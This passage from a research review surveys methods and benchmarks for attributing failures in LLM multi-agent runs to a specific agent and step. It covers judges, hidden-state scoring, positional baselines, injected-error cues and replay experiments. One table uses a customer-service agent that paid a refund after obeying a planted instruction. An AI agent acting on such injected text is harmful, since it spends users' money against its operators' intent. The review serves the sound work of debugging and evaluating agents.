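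Three experts divided up the runs. For each run they recorded the agent at fault, the step and the reason, and noted whether they were unsure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those labels until everyone agreed, and then each expert checked another's work. The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts judged this by reading and discussion, without running the corrected systems.

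### Three ways to ask a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures, mainly with GPT-4o as the judge. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the transcript one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

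The best procedure for naming the agent was all-at-once, with 53.5% correct. The best for naming the step was step-by-step, with 14.2%. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the task's right answer in the judge's prompt. The separate results for the step, in percent, were:

| | Algorithm-generated, answer given | Algorithm-generated, no answer | Hand-crafted, answer given | Hand-crafted, no answer |
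|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Without the right answer, all three procedures did worse than random guessing on the short runs. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are few agents to choose from, although 53.5% is still well above the 12% to 29% expected by chance.

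On the hand-crafted system's runs, judges that read the whole transcript at once landed within five steps of the expert's label 43% of the time, compared with 34% for judges that read step by step. Reading step by step also used about five times as many tokens. Its accuracy fell steeply in longer runs, which is unsurprising because the judge stops at the first step it flags. If it wrongly flagged just 5% of correct steps, it would stop too early in about half of the runs whose decisive step was the fifteenth.

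### Training on replayed and corrupted runs

One response was to train a judge for the task, but training requires far more labelled failures than three experts can produce. AgenTracer generates labels automatically in two ways. For a failed run, a language model given the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. For a successful run, AgenTracer corrupts a randomly chosen step and lets the system continue. If the run then fails, the corrupted step is the label.

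This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. The researchers used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depended on naming the right agent and half on how close the predicted step $\hat{t}$ came to the label:

$$r_{\text{step}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{t}-t^*)^2}{2}\right)$$

An exact match scores 1, a miss by one step 0.61 and a miss by two steps 0.14.

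When the model wasn't given the right answers, training raised its step accuracy on Who&When from 5.6% to 37.3% for algorithm-generated systems and from 3.5% to 20.7% for the hand-crafted one. This small trained judge roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model and one of the strongest general models of 2025, which scored 38.8% and 19.0% with no special training.

The automatic labels can be wrong when agents act randomly. Suppose an agent picks up the key but turns it the wrong way at step 9. The procedure first replays the run from step 1, which does nothing, and the agent succeeds 45% of the time. Whenever it succeeds, the procedure labels step 1 as the failing step instead of step 9. A single replay can't distinguish a correction that helped from a second attempt that happened to go better.

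Deliberately inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same judge, GLM-5.2, whole transcripts from Who&When and from Who&When Pro, a later collection built by injecting errors. The judge identified the exact step in 18% of the Who&When runs and 70% of the Pro runs. The collections also differ in other ways, and Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs, but a gap this large is a reason not to assume that a judge that finds injected errors will find natural ones as often.

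### Following information from step to step

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, gives the judge a map of which steps used the results of earlier ones. A language model works out the system's conventions, such as which message answers which tool request, and a program uses them to link the steps. The model then adds links wherever a later step uses an earlier value, instruction or conclusion. It marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what happened to those errors afterwards, and chooses one step as the point of failure. For long runs, it reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

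One Who&When task is to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieves a table at step 12, another agent compares the rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports five shared films when the correct number is six. The links run from step 12 to 16 to 19. The table lists the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and used the film just below it instead. DeFA therefore attributes the failure to step 16, as the experts did.

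With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs. The best of seven other methods found it in 43.5%. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between errors and their effects from the judge's final input but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, accuracy fell to 40.2%, so most of the advantage came from the links. But a language model infers many of these links, and it can miss or misread them. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

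Using GLM-5.2 on Who&When Pro, DeFA located the failing step in 80.3% of runs but named the right category of error in 41.0%.

### Errors that are repaired along the way

In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or 7.6 per run, but only one per run was the labelled cause of failure. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed in place without affecting anything, as when an agent miscounts its search results but never uses the count. A judge that only spots errors will therefore find many that didn't cause the failure.

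TRAJDEBUG tracks each error through the run. To report an error, the judge must quote both the mistaken statement and the text it contradicts, which may come from the task, an earlier observation or the same step. The method groups repeated appearances of the same error and classifies each group by whether the agent corrected it and whether it left a lasting effect, such as an order that can't be cancelled or a false belief that reaches the final answer. A corrected error also remains a candidate cause if correcting it took more than half of the run. The judge then chooses the cause from the remaining candidates.

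Across seven sets of failed runs, TRAJDEBUG averaged 34.1% accuracy, compared with 25.7% when the same model read the transcript directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly, reached 31.3%. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG found the labelled step in 21 of 86 cases, and the same model reading the transcript directly found it in 15. Much of the benefit came from how the method shortens distant parts of a transcript. When the researchers cut the history off instead, average accuracy on their two new sets of runs fell from 38.6% to 17.6%.

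Qi and colleagues also gave the diagnoses to an agent before it retried its failed tasks. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Feedback from a model that had only read the failed transcript raised it to 87.3%, so finding the step more accurately added little. The comparison also lacks agents that retried without feedback, some of which would probably have succeeded.

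### When the most conspicuous error is a consequence

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes the decisive step from the final symptom, where the failure becomes observable. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes a related problem called downstream contamination, in which every step after the first mistake works from a corrupted transcript. Failed tool calls, contradictions and repeated attempts to recover can look worse than the original mistake, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick a step that comes too late.

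In one Who&When run, a video-analysis agent writes code that loops over web search results without handling the case where the search returns nothing. The decisive mistake is this code, which looks plausible, but any error detector would first flag the next step, a long error message.

SOAP, the paper's method, never asks a judge for a verdict. A small open model reads the transcript, and the method uses its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. Averaging them over the tokens of step $t$ gives a vector $v_t$. The researchers collect these vectors from other failed runs, without marking which steps were wrong, and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions $V_c$ in which they lie. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so ordinary steps dominate these directions. The suspicion score is high for a step that has little weight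 along a chosen band $C$ of them:

$$S(s_t) = \frac{1}{q(v_t)+\epsilon}, \qquad q(v_t) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\langle v_t, V_c\rangle^2$$

SOAP then passes suspicion backwards. While a language model reads a step, its attention weights show how much it draws on each earlier step. Let $u_{ik}$ be the share of step $k$'s attention to earlier steps that goes to step $i$, and let $U_i$ be the total of these shares over all later steps $k$. Each step's score rises by $\bar{S}_i$, the weighted average of the scores of the later steps that draw on it, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$:

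$$\bar{S}_i = \frac{1}{U_i}\sum_{k>i} u_{ik}\,S(s_k), \qquad \tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma\,\bar{S}_i$$

Suppose the faulty code scores 4, the error message 6 and a closing message 2, and each step draws only on the one before it. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the new scores are:

| | Score alone | Passed back | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 4 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Error message | 6 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 7.2 |
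| Closing message | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The highest score moves from the error message to the code that caused it.

The same arithmetic can also shift the blame from the right step to a wrong one. In the film example, suppose the correct table at step 12 scored 4, the misreading at step 16 scored 6 and the final answer scored 2. SOAP would then blame the table instead of the misreading. Attention shows that a later step drew on an earlier one, but not whether the earlier one was wrong.

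Passing suspicion backwards raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the algorithm-generated runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the hand-crafted system's runs. A simple penalty for later steps, which ignores how steps depend on one another, reached 40.7% on the algorithm-generated runs, so most of the gain there depended on attention.

Hidden states alone may be a weak basis for finding the cause. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states separate root-cause steps from others only to a limited extent, and trained a network to transform them into more useful representations. SOAP's results also depend heavily on the band of directions. On the algorithm-generated runs, before any rescoring, the chosen band gave 39.2%, compared with 12.7% for the leading directions. The SOAP researchers used labelled steps from a fifth of the runs to choose the band and other settings,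 so the method needs some labels, although not to compute the directions.

### How accurate the methods are now

The comparison in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, from October 2026, tested methods on the same runs without giving any of them the right answers. ErrorProbe, the strongest prompting method with the small model, traces backwards from visible symptoms and uses several model calls to propose and verify explanations. OAT learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from them. The results are percentages of decisive steps found in Who&When:

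| | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| All at once, Qwen3.5-9B | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| OAT, Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| ErrorProbe, Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| Best prompting method with GPT-5 | 49.2 | 25.3 |

SOAP with a 9-billion-parameter model roughly matched the best GPT-5 judge on short runs and beat it on long ones. It took less than a second per run, compared with about six seconds for ErrorProbe on the same model. But the test sets contained only 63 and 29 runs, so a single run changes the score by 1.6 or 3.4 percentage points. Even averaged over three random splits, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

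A shortlist of steps may be more useful than a single answer to someone debugging by hand. SOAP's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive one in 75% of the algorithm-generated runs and 43% of the hand-crafted system's runs.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), published in November, reports newer results, with a more recent frontier model among the judges. Its method, also called CoLFA, starts from the final result and uses fixed rules to find the earlier steps that fed into it, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names or phrases that reappear. It then replaces repeated text with references and gives the judge the shortened record in a single call.

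With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and the right answers supplied, CoLFA found 46.2% of the decisive steps in Who&When, and all-at-once reading found 28.3%. With two cheaper models as judges, CoLFA found 44.6% and 46.7%, and all-at-once reading found 17.4% and 9.8%. The stronger judge improved all-at-once reading a good deal but made almost no difference to CoLFA, the best method.

On the hand-crafted system's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the failing step in 2 of 58 cases when it read the transcript all at once. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found it in 16 of the same 58 cases from the full transcript, without being told the right answers. The two experiments used different prompts as well as different models, so scores from separate papers are hard to compare even when the dataset is the same.

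Luo and colleagues also tested the methods on LongRCA, which contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. When the methods weren't given the right answers, CoLFA again did best, finding the labelled step in 23.6% of runs. Its predictions were off by an average of 35 steps. All-at-once reading found the labelled step in about 1% of runs.

### Letting the judge see more

Some of these errors may be impossible to locate from the record the judge receives. The Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt and context it was given. If an agent doesn't use an important fact, a reader may be unable to tell whether it overlooked the fact or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such transcripts.

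They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent. It records every agent's inputs as well as its outputs, along with the system's configuration, and comes with working copies of the systems. Their best judge for reading these records was itself an agent that could search through them. Given the right answers, its accuracy depended on what the records contained:

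| | Agent named correctly | Step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Full records helped the judge identify the failing step more than they helped it identify the responsible agent. The judge still missed the labelled step in about 70% of cases, so hidden inputs explain only part of the difficulty.

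TraceElephant also defines the failing step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking account of each agent's duties. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. TraceElephant's annotators blame the second agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under the Who&When definition, the invented fact is decisive, because it came earlier and correcting it would have led to success. On a run like this, a judge that names the same step under both definitions must be wrong under one of them.

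Accuracy also depends on when the failing step occurs. For Magentic-One, judges found 8% of the failing steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor early plan often shows no effect until later work fails, which fits the idea of downstream contamination.

In a final experiment, the judge proposed candidate steps, restarted the system from those points, and checked what happened when something changed. This increased the number of failing steps it located from 67 to 73 out of 220 when it had the right answers, and by three when it didn't.

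## Do the scores show that causes were found?

A judge that names the labelled step in 30% of failed runs may have identified what went wrong in those runs, or it may have relied on something that correlates with the label, such as the label's usual position in a run. Two studies from October 2026 tested for the second possibility. One scored rules that never read the run, and the other scored classifiers that read only one step at a time.

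### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested three content-blind rules, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. Their main source of failed runs was τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and a program checks the database at the end. They compared the rules with GPT-4o as a judge, and with a method that picks the step where the agent's internal activations differ most from those in successful runs. On three sets of runs by Llama agents, always naming the last step beat both. The figures for the rule and the activation method are:

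| Agent and domain | Failed runs | Always the last step | Activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| 8B model, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| 8B model, retail | 110 | 96% | 12% |

The rule does so well because most of these failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up while the goal is still achievable. In one four-step run, the agent reasons, looks up the customer's details, reasons again and transfers the customer to a human without changing the reservation. None of these steps made success impossible, because the agent could still have changed the reservation. The benchmark still requires a label, so the researchers label the step where the agent gave up, which is the transfer to a human or, if there was none, the last use of a tool. This method therefore places the label at or near the end of the run.

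A judge that looks for an early root cause will score below the rule on such runs, even if its reading is sensible. In the 70B agent's longer runs, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that they wanted the give-up point, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B ones. Much of its apparent failure came from using a different definition, although it still scored below the rule on both sets.

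### How many failures have a decisive step?

Naagarajan and Streif also checked how many failed runs contain an action that made success impossible. They replayed each run up to each step and then applied the correct actions to the database. If those actions still reach the goal after step 5 but not after step 6, step 6 is decisive in a strict sense, because even perfect behaviour afterwards could not have made the run succeed.

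Only 66 of the 8B agent's 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step in this sense. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail. It also depends on the agent. None of Mistral-24B's 30 airline failures had a decisive step, while 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, had one. The share depends heavily on the definition as well. For a coding agent, two ways of checking whether the reference fix still worked gave 7.6% and 52.4%.

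In 38 failures where replay had confirmed the step, the best content-blind rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for a random guess. Both figures are high because the runs are short. The rule's success on the full sets therefore came from the convention for labelling omissions and is weak evidence of how agents fail.

The replay test measures what a perfect agent could still achieve from each point, so a failure with no decisive step in this sense can still have a cause. If the key-and-door corridor had no step limit, an agent that left the key behind could always go back for it, and no step would put the door out of reach. But this agent never goes back, and its own chance of success falls from 0.45 to zero when it leaves the key.

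### Subtracting what position alone achieves

To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif report a method's positional lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best content-blind rule on the same runs:

$$L(f) = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

For the 8B agent's airline failures, the activation method finds 18 of 34 labelled steps and the last-step rule finds 30, so the lift is $0.53 - 0.88 = -0.35$. On the same airline tasks, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B more often fails by doing something harmful, and the last-step rule is right only 15% of the time. A judge that finds 32% of those steps has a lift of $+0.17$. The judge's 32% is better evidence of skill than the activation method's 53%, although the judge's advantage over the last-step rule was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

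They also applied the correction to published results on Who&When. The best of the three rules was always naming the first step for the short, algorithm-generated runs (15.9% correct) and always naming the last for the hand-crafted system's runs (12.1%). RAFFLES, CHIEF and CORRECT are three more systems for finding failing steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the lift in percentage points in brackets:

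| | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6 (+35.7) | 27.6 (+15.5) |
| CHIEF | not included | 29.3 (+17.2) |
| CORRECT | 38.1 (+22.2) | 17.2 (+5.1, uncertain) |
| AgenTracer, no answers given | 37.3 (+21.4) | 20.7 (+8.6, uncertain) |
| Best result in the original study | 25.4 (+9.5, uncertain) | 8.6 (−3.4, uncertain) |

"Uncertain" means that the 95% interval for the lift includes zero. The original prompting methods therefore show no clear skill on either set, while several later systems do, mainly on short runs. A slightly richer set of rules gives a higher baseline. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, more than the original study's best method achieved. RAFFLES, CORRECT and AgenTracer score well above 26.0% on those runs, as does SOAP, the hidden-state method that found 47.6% of the steps in its own smaller test set.

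The methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves did worse. Of 30 pairings of a method with a set of runs, six beat the best rule after correction, and none of the six involved agent runs. In all six, a judge looked for the first wrong step in a written mathematics solution. On grade-school problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B found 52% of the errors, while the best rule found 19%. The corrected comparison can therefore detect skill.

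A positive lift shows that a method used something in the text beyond position, but that something need not be evidence of a mistake.

### Traces left by injected errors

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests of what a judge relies on:

- **Input restriction:** give a simple predictor only part of the run, such as one step's text, and see whether it can still find the label.
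- **Cue following:** move a suspected cue while leaving the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answers change.
- **Residual accuracy:** score the judge only on runs that the simple predictor gets wrong.
- **Aggregation:** see whether a ranking of two methods survives a different mix of failures or a different scoring formula.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its builders start from a successful run, replay the beginning exactly, add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit an error at one step, and let the run continue. According to Jin and colleagues, the benchmark keeps a run only if the outcome changes from success to failure. Each failure therefore comes with a success that began the same way, which is better evidence about the cause than an expert's reading. It isn't conclusive for a single run, because an agent that acts partly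 at random could also have failed later for another reason.

Xu and Gao studied ALFAgent, which does household tasks in a text game and writes down its reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on labelled runs of other tasks. It scores each step using only the words in that step and picks the step with the highest score. The classifier found the injected error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs by smolagents, the only other text system in the benchmark that records reasoning at each step. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run but was not trained on the labels, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

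In one of these runs, the agent is looking for a book. At step 7 it finds a drawer empty, and at step 8 it writes that the book "has been accounted for" and heads for the sofa to put it down. A reader would normally catch this by comparing the two steps, but the classifier never does. It relies partly on words such as "already", "so" and "now", which make it more likely to pick a step as the error. Some injected errors are much more obvious. In 46 of the 53 runs where the agent was made to loop, its reasoning at the error begins with the words "Repetitive loop". Without these stock phrases, the classifier still found 98.4% of the errors.

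The agent may have stated its mistakes plainly, or the added instruction may have affected its wording. Xu and Gao's tests on ALFAgent can't distinguish these explanations, but a comparison on AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural failures, somewhat supports the second. On its agent tasks, when failures were injected, a classifier that used a turn's words scored 64%, against 45% for one that used only features such as the turn's position and length. When failures were natural, the classifier that used words scored lower, at 58% against 63%.

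The procedure leaves another clue in ALFAgent, where the steps after the injected error record actions but no reasoning. The last step with any reasoning is therefore the error in 310 of 311 runs. Position also helps identify the error in several other parts of the benchmark. Always naming the last or second-to-last step, depending on the system, is right for 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs.

These findings help explain why judges do so much better on this benchmark than on natural failures. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because scores on them are "nearly saturated". Injected errors may also change which part of the task is hard. On *Who&When Pro*, the dependency-tracing method of Deng and colleagues located the failing step about twice as often as it named the right category of error. By contrast, *VERSE* (2026) found in a replay study of about 300 coding tasks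 that reading a run identified the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step.

### What happens when the cue moves

That a cue exists doesn't mean that a judge uses it. To test this, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning about the task for the empty steps after the error. The reasoning then continued to the end of the run, while the error stayed in the same place. They tested general models with no special training, and two small models that they had fine-tuned twice each on ALFAgent's labels:

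| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Accuracy with reasoning continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% in both runs | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

The untrained judges lost at most 9 points, but the fine-tuned ones lost between 31 and 99. The one-step classifier, which has no information about where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points on the altered runs, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the larger losses. In a further check, adding a stock sentence to every step before the error did not lower the fine-tuned judges' scores, but adding it after the error lowered them by 1 to 59 points, because these judges had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

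But they had not simply learned to name the last step with reasoning. After the change, at most 8.4% of the answers that had named the old stopping point moved to the new one. The rest of the answers that left the old point were spread over other steps after the error. Someone who counted only the answers that followed the cue would have concluded that the cue had little effect.

This experiment covers one agent system whose errors all come from one procedure, so it doesn't show that every judge trained on artificial errors fails in this way. AgenTracer was also trained partly on deliberately corrupted runs, but the failures in Who&When are natural, so its improvement on the short runs can't come from detecting traces of injected errors.

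### Ties that depend on the scoring

On AFTraj's official test, a classifier that reads one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 are equally accurate. They succeed on different failures, as the number of errors that each one found shows:

| Failures in the test | Found by the one-turn classifier | Found by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 injected | 71 | 52 |
| 55 natural | 11 | 30 |
| All 163 | 82 | 82 |

GPT-4.1 would have outscored the classifier if the test had contained fewer injected failures. The two methods had only 36 of their 82 successes in common. GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, so it can find many errors that aren't visible in a single turn. Xu and Gao caution that the two kinds of failure also come from different tasks. All the coding failures are injected, for example, so the type of task may account for part of the difference.

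The scoring formula can affect results as much as the mix of cases does. Aegis, another benchmark, tests how well a method identifies which agents in a conversation were at fault. Its micro-F1 score combines the share of named agents who were at fault with the share of faulty agents who were named. Blaming every agent scores 49.2% on this measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. If an answer counts only when it names exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

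### Labels compared with the agent's measured chances

The labels themselves may not mark the steps that changed an agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues measured that chance along 47 failed coding runs and asked four language-model judges to name the first mistake in each run. The judges named a step in 162 of their 188 answers, but at 107 of those steps (66%) the measured chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Shen and colleagues also tested 10 steps from a human annotator's labels, and the chance did not drop at 5 of them.

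Some of this mismatch arises because the labels and the estimates measure different things. The judges looked for the earliest mistake, which needn't be the one that most reduced the agent's chances. A mistake that the agent always makes causes no drop, even if correcting it would rescue the run, just as picking up a key has no advantage if the agent always does it. The estimates are also fairly rough, with at least 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step, so they can miss a small drop. Even so, a judge that matches such labels perfectly would often pick steps where the agent's chances didn't measurably change.

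### Should there be one label at all?

Many failed runs contain more than one error. *TRAIL* (2025) released 148 runs in which people had marked errors in detail, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on finding them. Naagarajan and Streif later examined 143 of the runs and found that 81.1% contained more than one marked error, with an average of four. When they chose one error per run as the label, GPT-4o never named it exactly, though it came within two steps in 18% of cases.

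A run with several errors does not necessarily have several causes of failure, because agents repair many of their mistakes and others never affect the result. Error labels can also be in the wrong place. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that *TRAIL*'s annotators sometimes marked the tool's record and sometimes the model's own message, even for related problems, and that the marked text was not always where the error began. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which introduced the OAT method, calls such labels costly and inherently ambiguous.

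*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) measured the ambiguity directly. Three experts independently read the same 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts agreed on 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one expert marked the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the task should have been done. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first and blame the step where they wrote code instead, while another would accept either approach.

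Therefore, In and colleagues rank the steps in each run by how many experts marked them. They also ask a model for its answer several times and rank the steps by how often it names them. They compare the two rankings with a score that gives most weight to the top places and has a maximum of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-crafted system, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs from automatically generated systems, where a random ranking scored 0.31. Combining answers from different models produced higher scores.

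They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated judges by accepting only one answer. Their results do show that judges can find steps that experts also object to. But their experts marked every contributing step, so the experts' disagreement doesn't show how often they would have chosen different steps as the single decisive one. They also compared the models only with random rankings. If experts tend to mark the same parts of a run, a ranking that ignores the steps' content could also score well above random.

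The case for a single label is mostly practical. A program can quickly check for an exact match, and two research groups can compare results without relying on another model to judge them. Three experts spent about 346 hours in total marking In and colleagues' 289 runs, and their scoring of explanations requires another judge. A developer with a broken system also has to start somewhere, and one step is easier to act on than a list of eight. In and colleagues' own ranking helps with this by putting the steps that all the experts marked at the top. A single label is also correct when one action really did put the goal out of reach, but it has to leave out some of the causes when several steps produce a failure together.

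Researchers can select data so that one label per run is enough. *CoEvo-RSI*, for example, trains only on runs with a single error. This makes the training labels clearer, but the judge isn't trained on runs where choosing a step is hard. For omissions, judges need to be able to answer that no single step made success impossible, and they may need encouragement to give that answer. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could answer that a run contained no mistake, but each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

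## What does re-running an agent from a chosen step measure?

Researchers with a working copy of the agent and its environment can test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a judge reading a transcript can only infer. They restore the situation just before a step, change something, and let the agent continue to the end. They repeat this many times, because the agent's later choices are partly random, and compare the outcomes with a baseline. The meaning of any difference depends on what they changed and which baseline they used.

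### Five ways to change a step

Researchers have several ways to restore the situation at a chosen step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) repeats every recorded action from the start in a simulated office and checks that each result matches the record exactly. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restarts the agents but answers their early requests to models and tools from the log. If a request differs from the recorded one, the replay stops.

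Causal Agent Replay, a tool Shah published in June 2026, offers five operations. The table shows them applied to the customer-service agent that paid a refund after reading a planted instruction.

| Operation | In the refund run | What a different outcome would show |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | Let the agent decide again whether to refund | The outcome depended on a choice this agent could have made differently |
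| Force an action | Make the agent refuse | Refusing would have helped, however unlikely this agent was to refuse |
| Change an observation | Alter the order details that the look-up returned | The outcome depended on that result |
| Change the context | Delete the planted instruction from the conversation | The outcome depended on that text |
| Change the policy | Let another model take over | Another agent would have ended the run differently |

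Resampling and forcing can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a step mattered. If an agent always leaves the key behind in the key-and-door corridor, resampling that choice changes nothing, but forcing the agent to take the key raises its chance of success from 0 to 0.9.

Someone also has to choose the forced action, and a correction can contain information the agent never had. The re-run may then succeed even if the agent did nothing wrong at that step. Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing one replacement action and removing or shortening its free text, so that the model proposing the correction can't send the agent a plan.

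*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits the context the model sees there, and samples several next actions from both the original and the edited context. This isolates the edit's effect on that decision but doesn't measure whether the run's final outcome would change.

### Why an idle step can look as costly as the decisive one

Shah's single-step estimator keeps everything before step $k$ as recorded, resamples step $k$, and lets the agent continue $K$ times. The cost of resampling a step in a successful run is the observed outcome $y$ minus the average new outcome:

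$$D_k = y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} Y_j(\text{resample } k)$$

For a successful run through the corridor, where the agent takes the key half the time and turns it the right way nine times in ten, we calculated what an unlimited number of replays would give:

| Step | Success rate, step resampled | Cost against the observed success | Success rate, step kept | Kept minus resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
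| 1, nothing happens | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2, takes the key | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 5, wanders | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 9, turns the key | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10, nothing happens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Resampling the idle step 5 lowers the success rate by 0.10 relative to the observed success, the same drop as resampling step 9, because the agent has to turn the key again in both cases. Steps 1 and 2 tie in the same way, so no threshold on the size of the drop can separate the steps in either pair.

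The last column removes the problem by comparing two sets of continuations. In one, the agent repeats its recorded action at step $k$, and in the other it chooses again. Both sets go through the same later chances, which cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{keep } a_k] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{resample } a_k] = Q^\pi(s_k,a_k) - V^\pi(s_k) = A^\pi(s_k,a_k)$$

Re-running an agent from a chosen step measures the step's advantage by experiment instead of estimating it with a network. This assumes that the environment generates a new response to the repeated action. If researchers also restore the action's recorded result, they measure the change in value, which counts any luck in that result as part of the step.

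### The last step that still matters

Shah handles the tie differently, by choosing the point of commitment, which is the latest step whose cost is reliably different from zero (here, step 9). To judge reliability, Shah computes a bootstrap interval for each cost by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing replays and measuring how much the estimated cost varies.

The rule is unreliable with only 20 replays per step. At that number, a standard 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four replays fail. The expected number of failures at step 9 is two, so by our calculation four or more occur only 13% of the time. The same is true of each of the six wandering steps, so the rule would select a wandering step in about half of all analyses, step 2 in 37% and step 9 in 13%. With 100 replays per step, it would select step 9 about 99% of the time.

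Shah tested the estimator on a simulated three-step process in which the middle step decides the outcome. The estimator identified that step, and resampling the later step had no significant effect. This shows that the method works when a decision fully determines the outcome, but it is weaker evidence for agents that can still make mistakes while carrying out a decision.

### Three effects in a four-step chain

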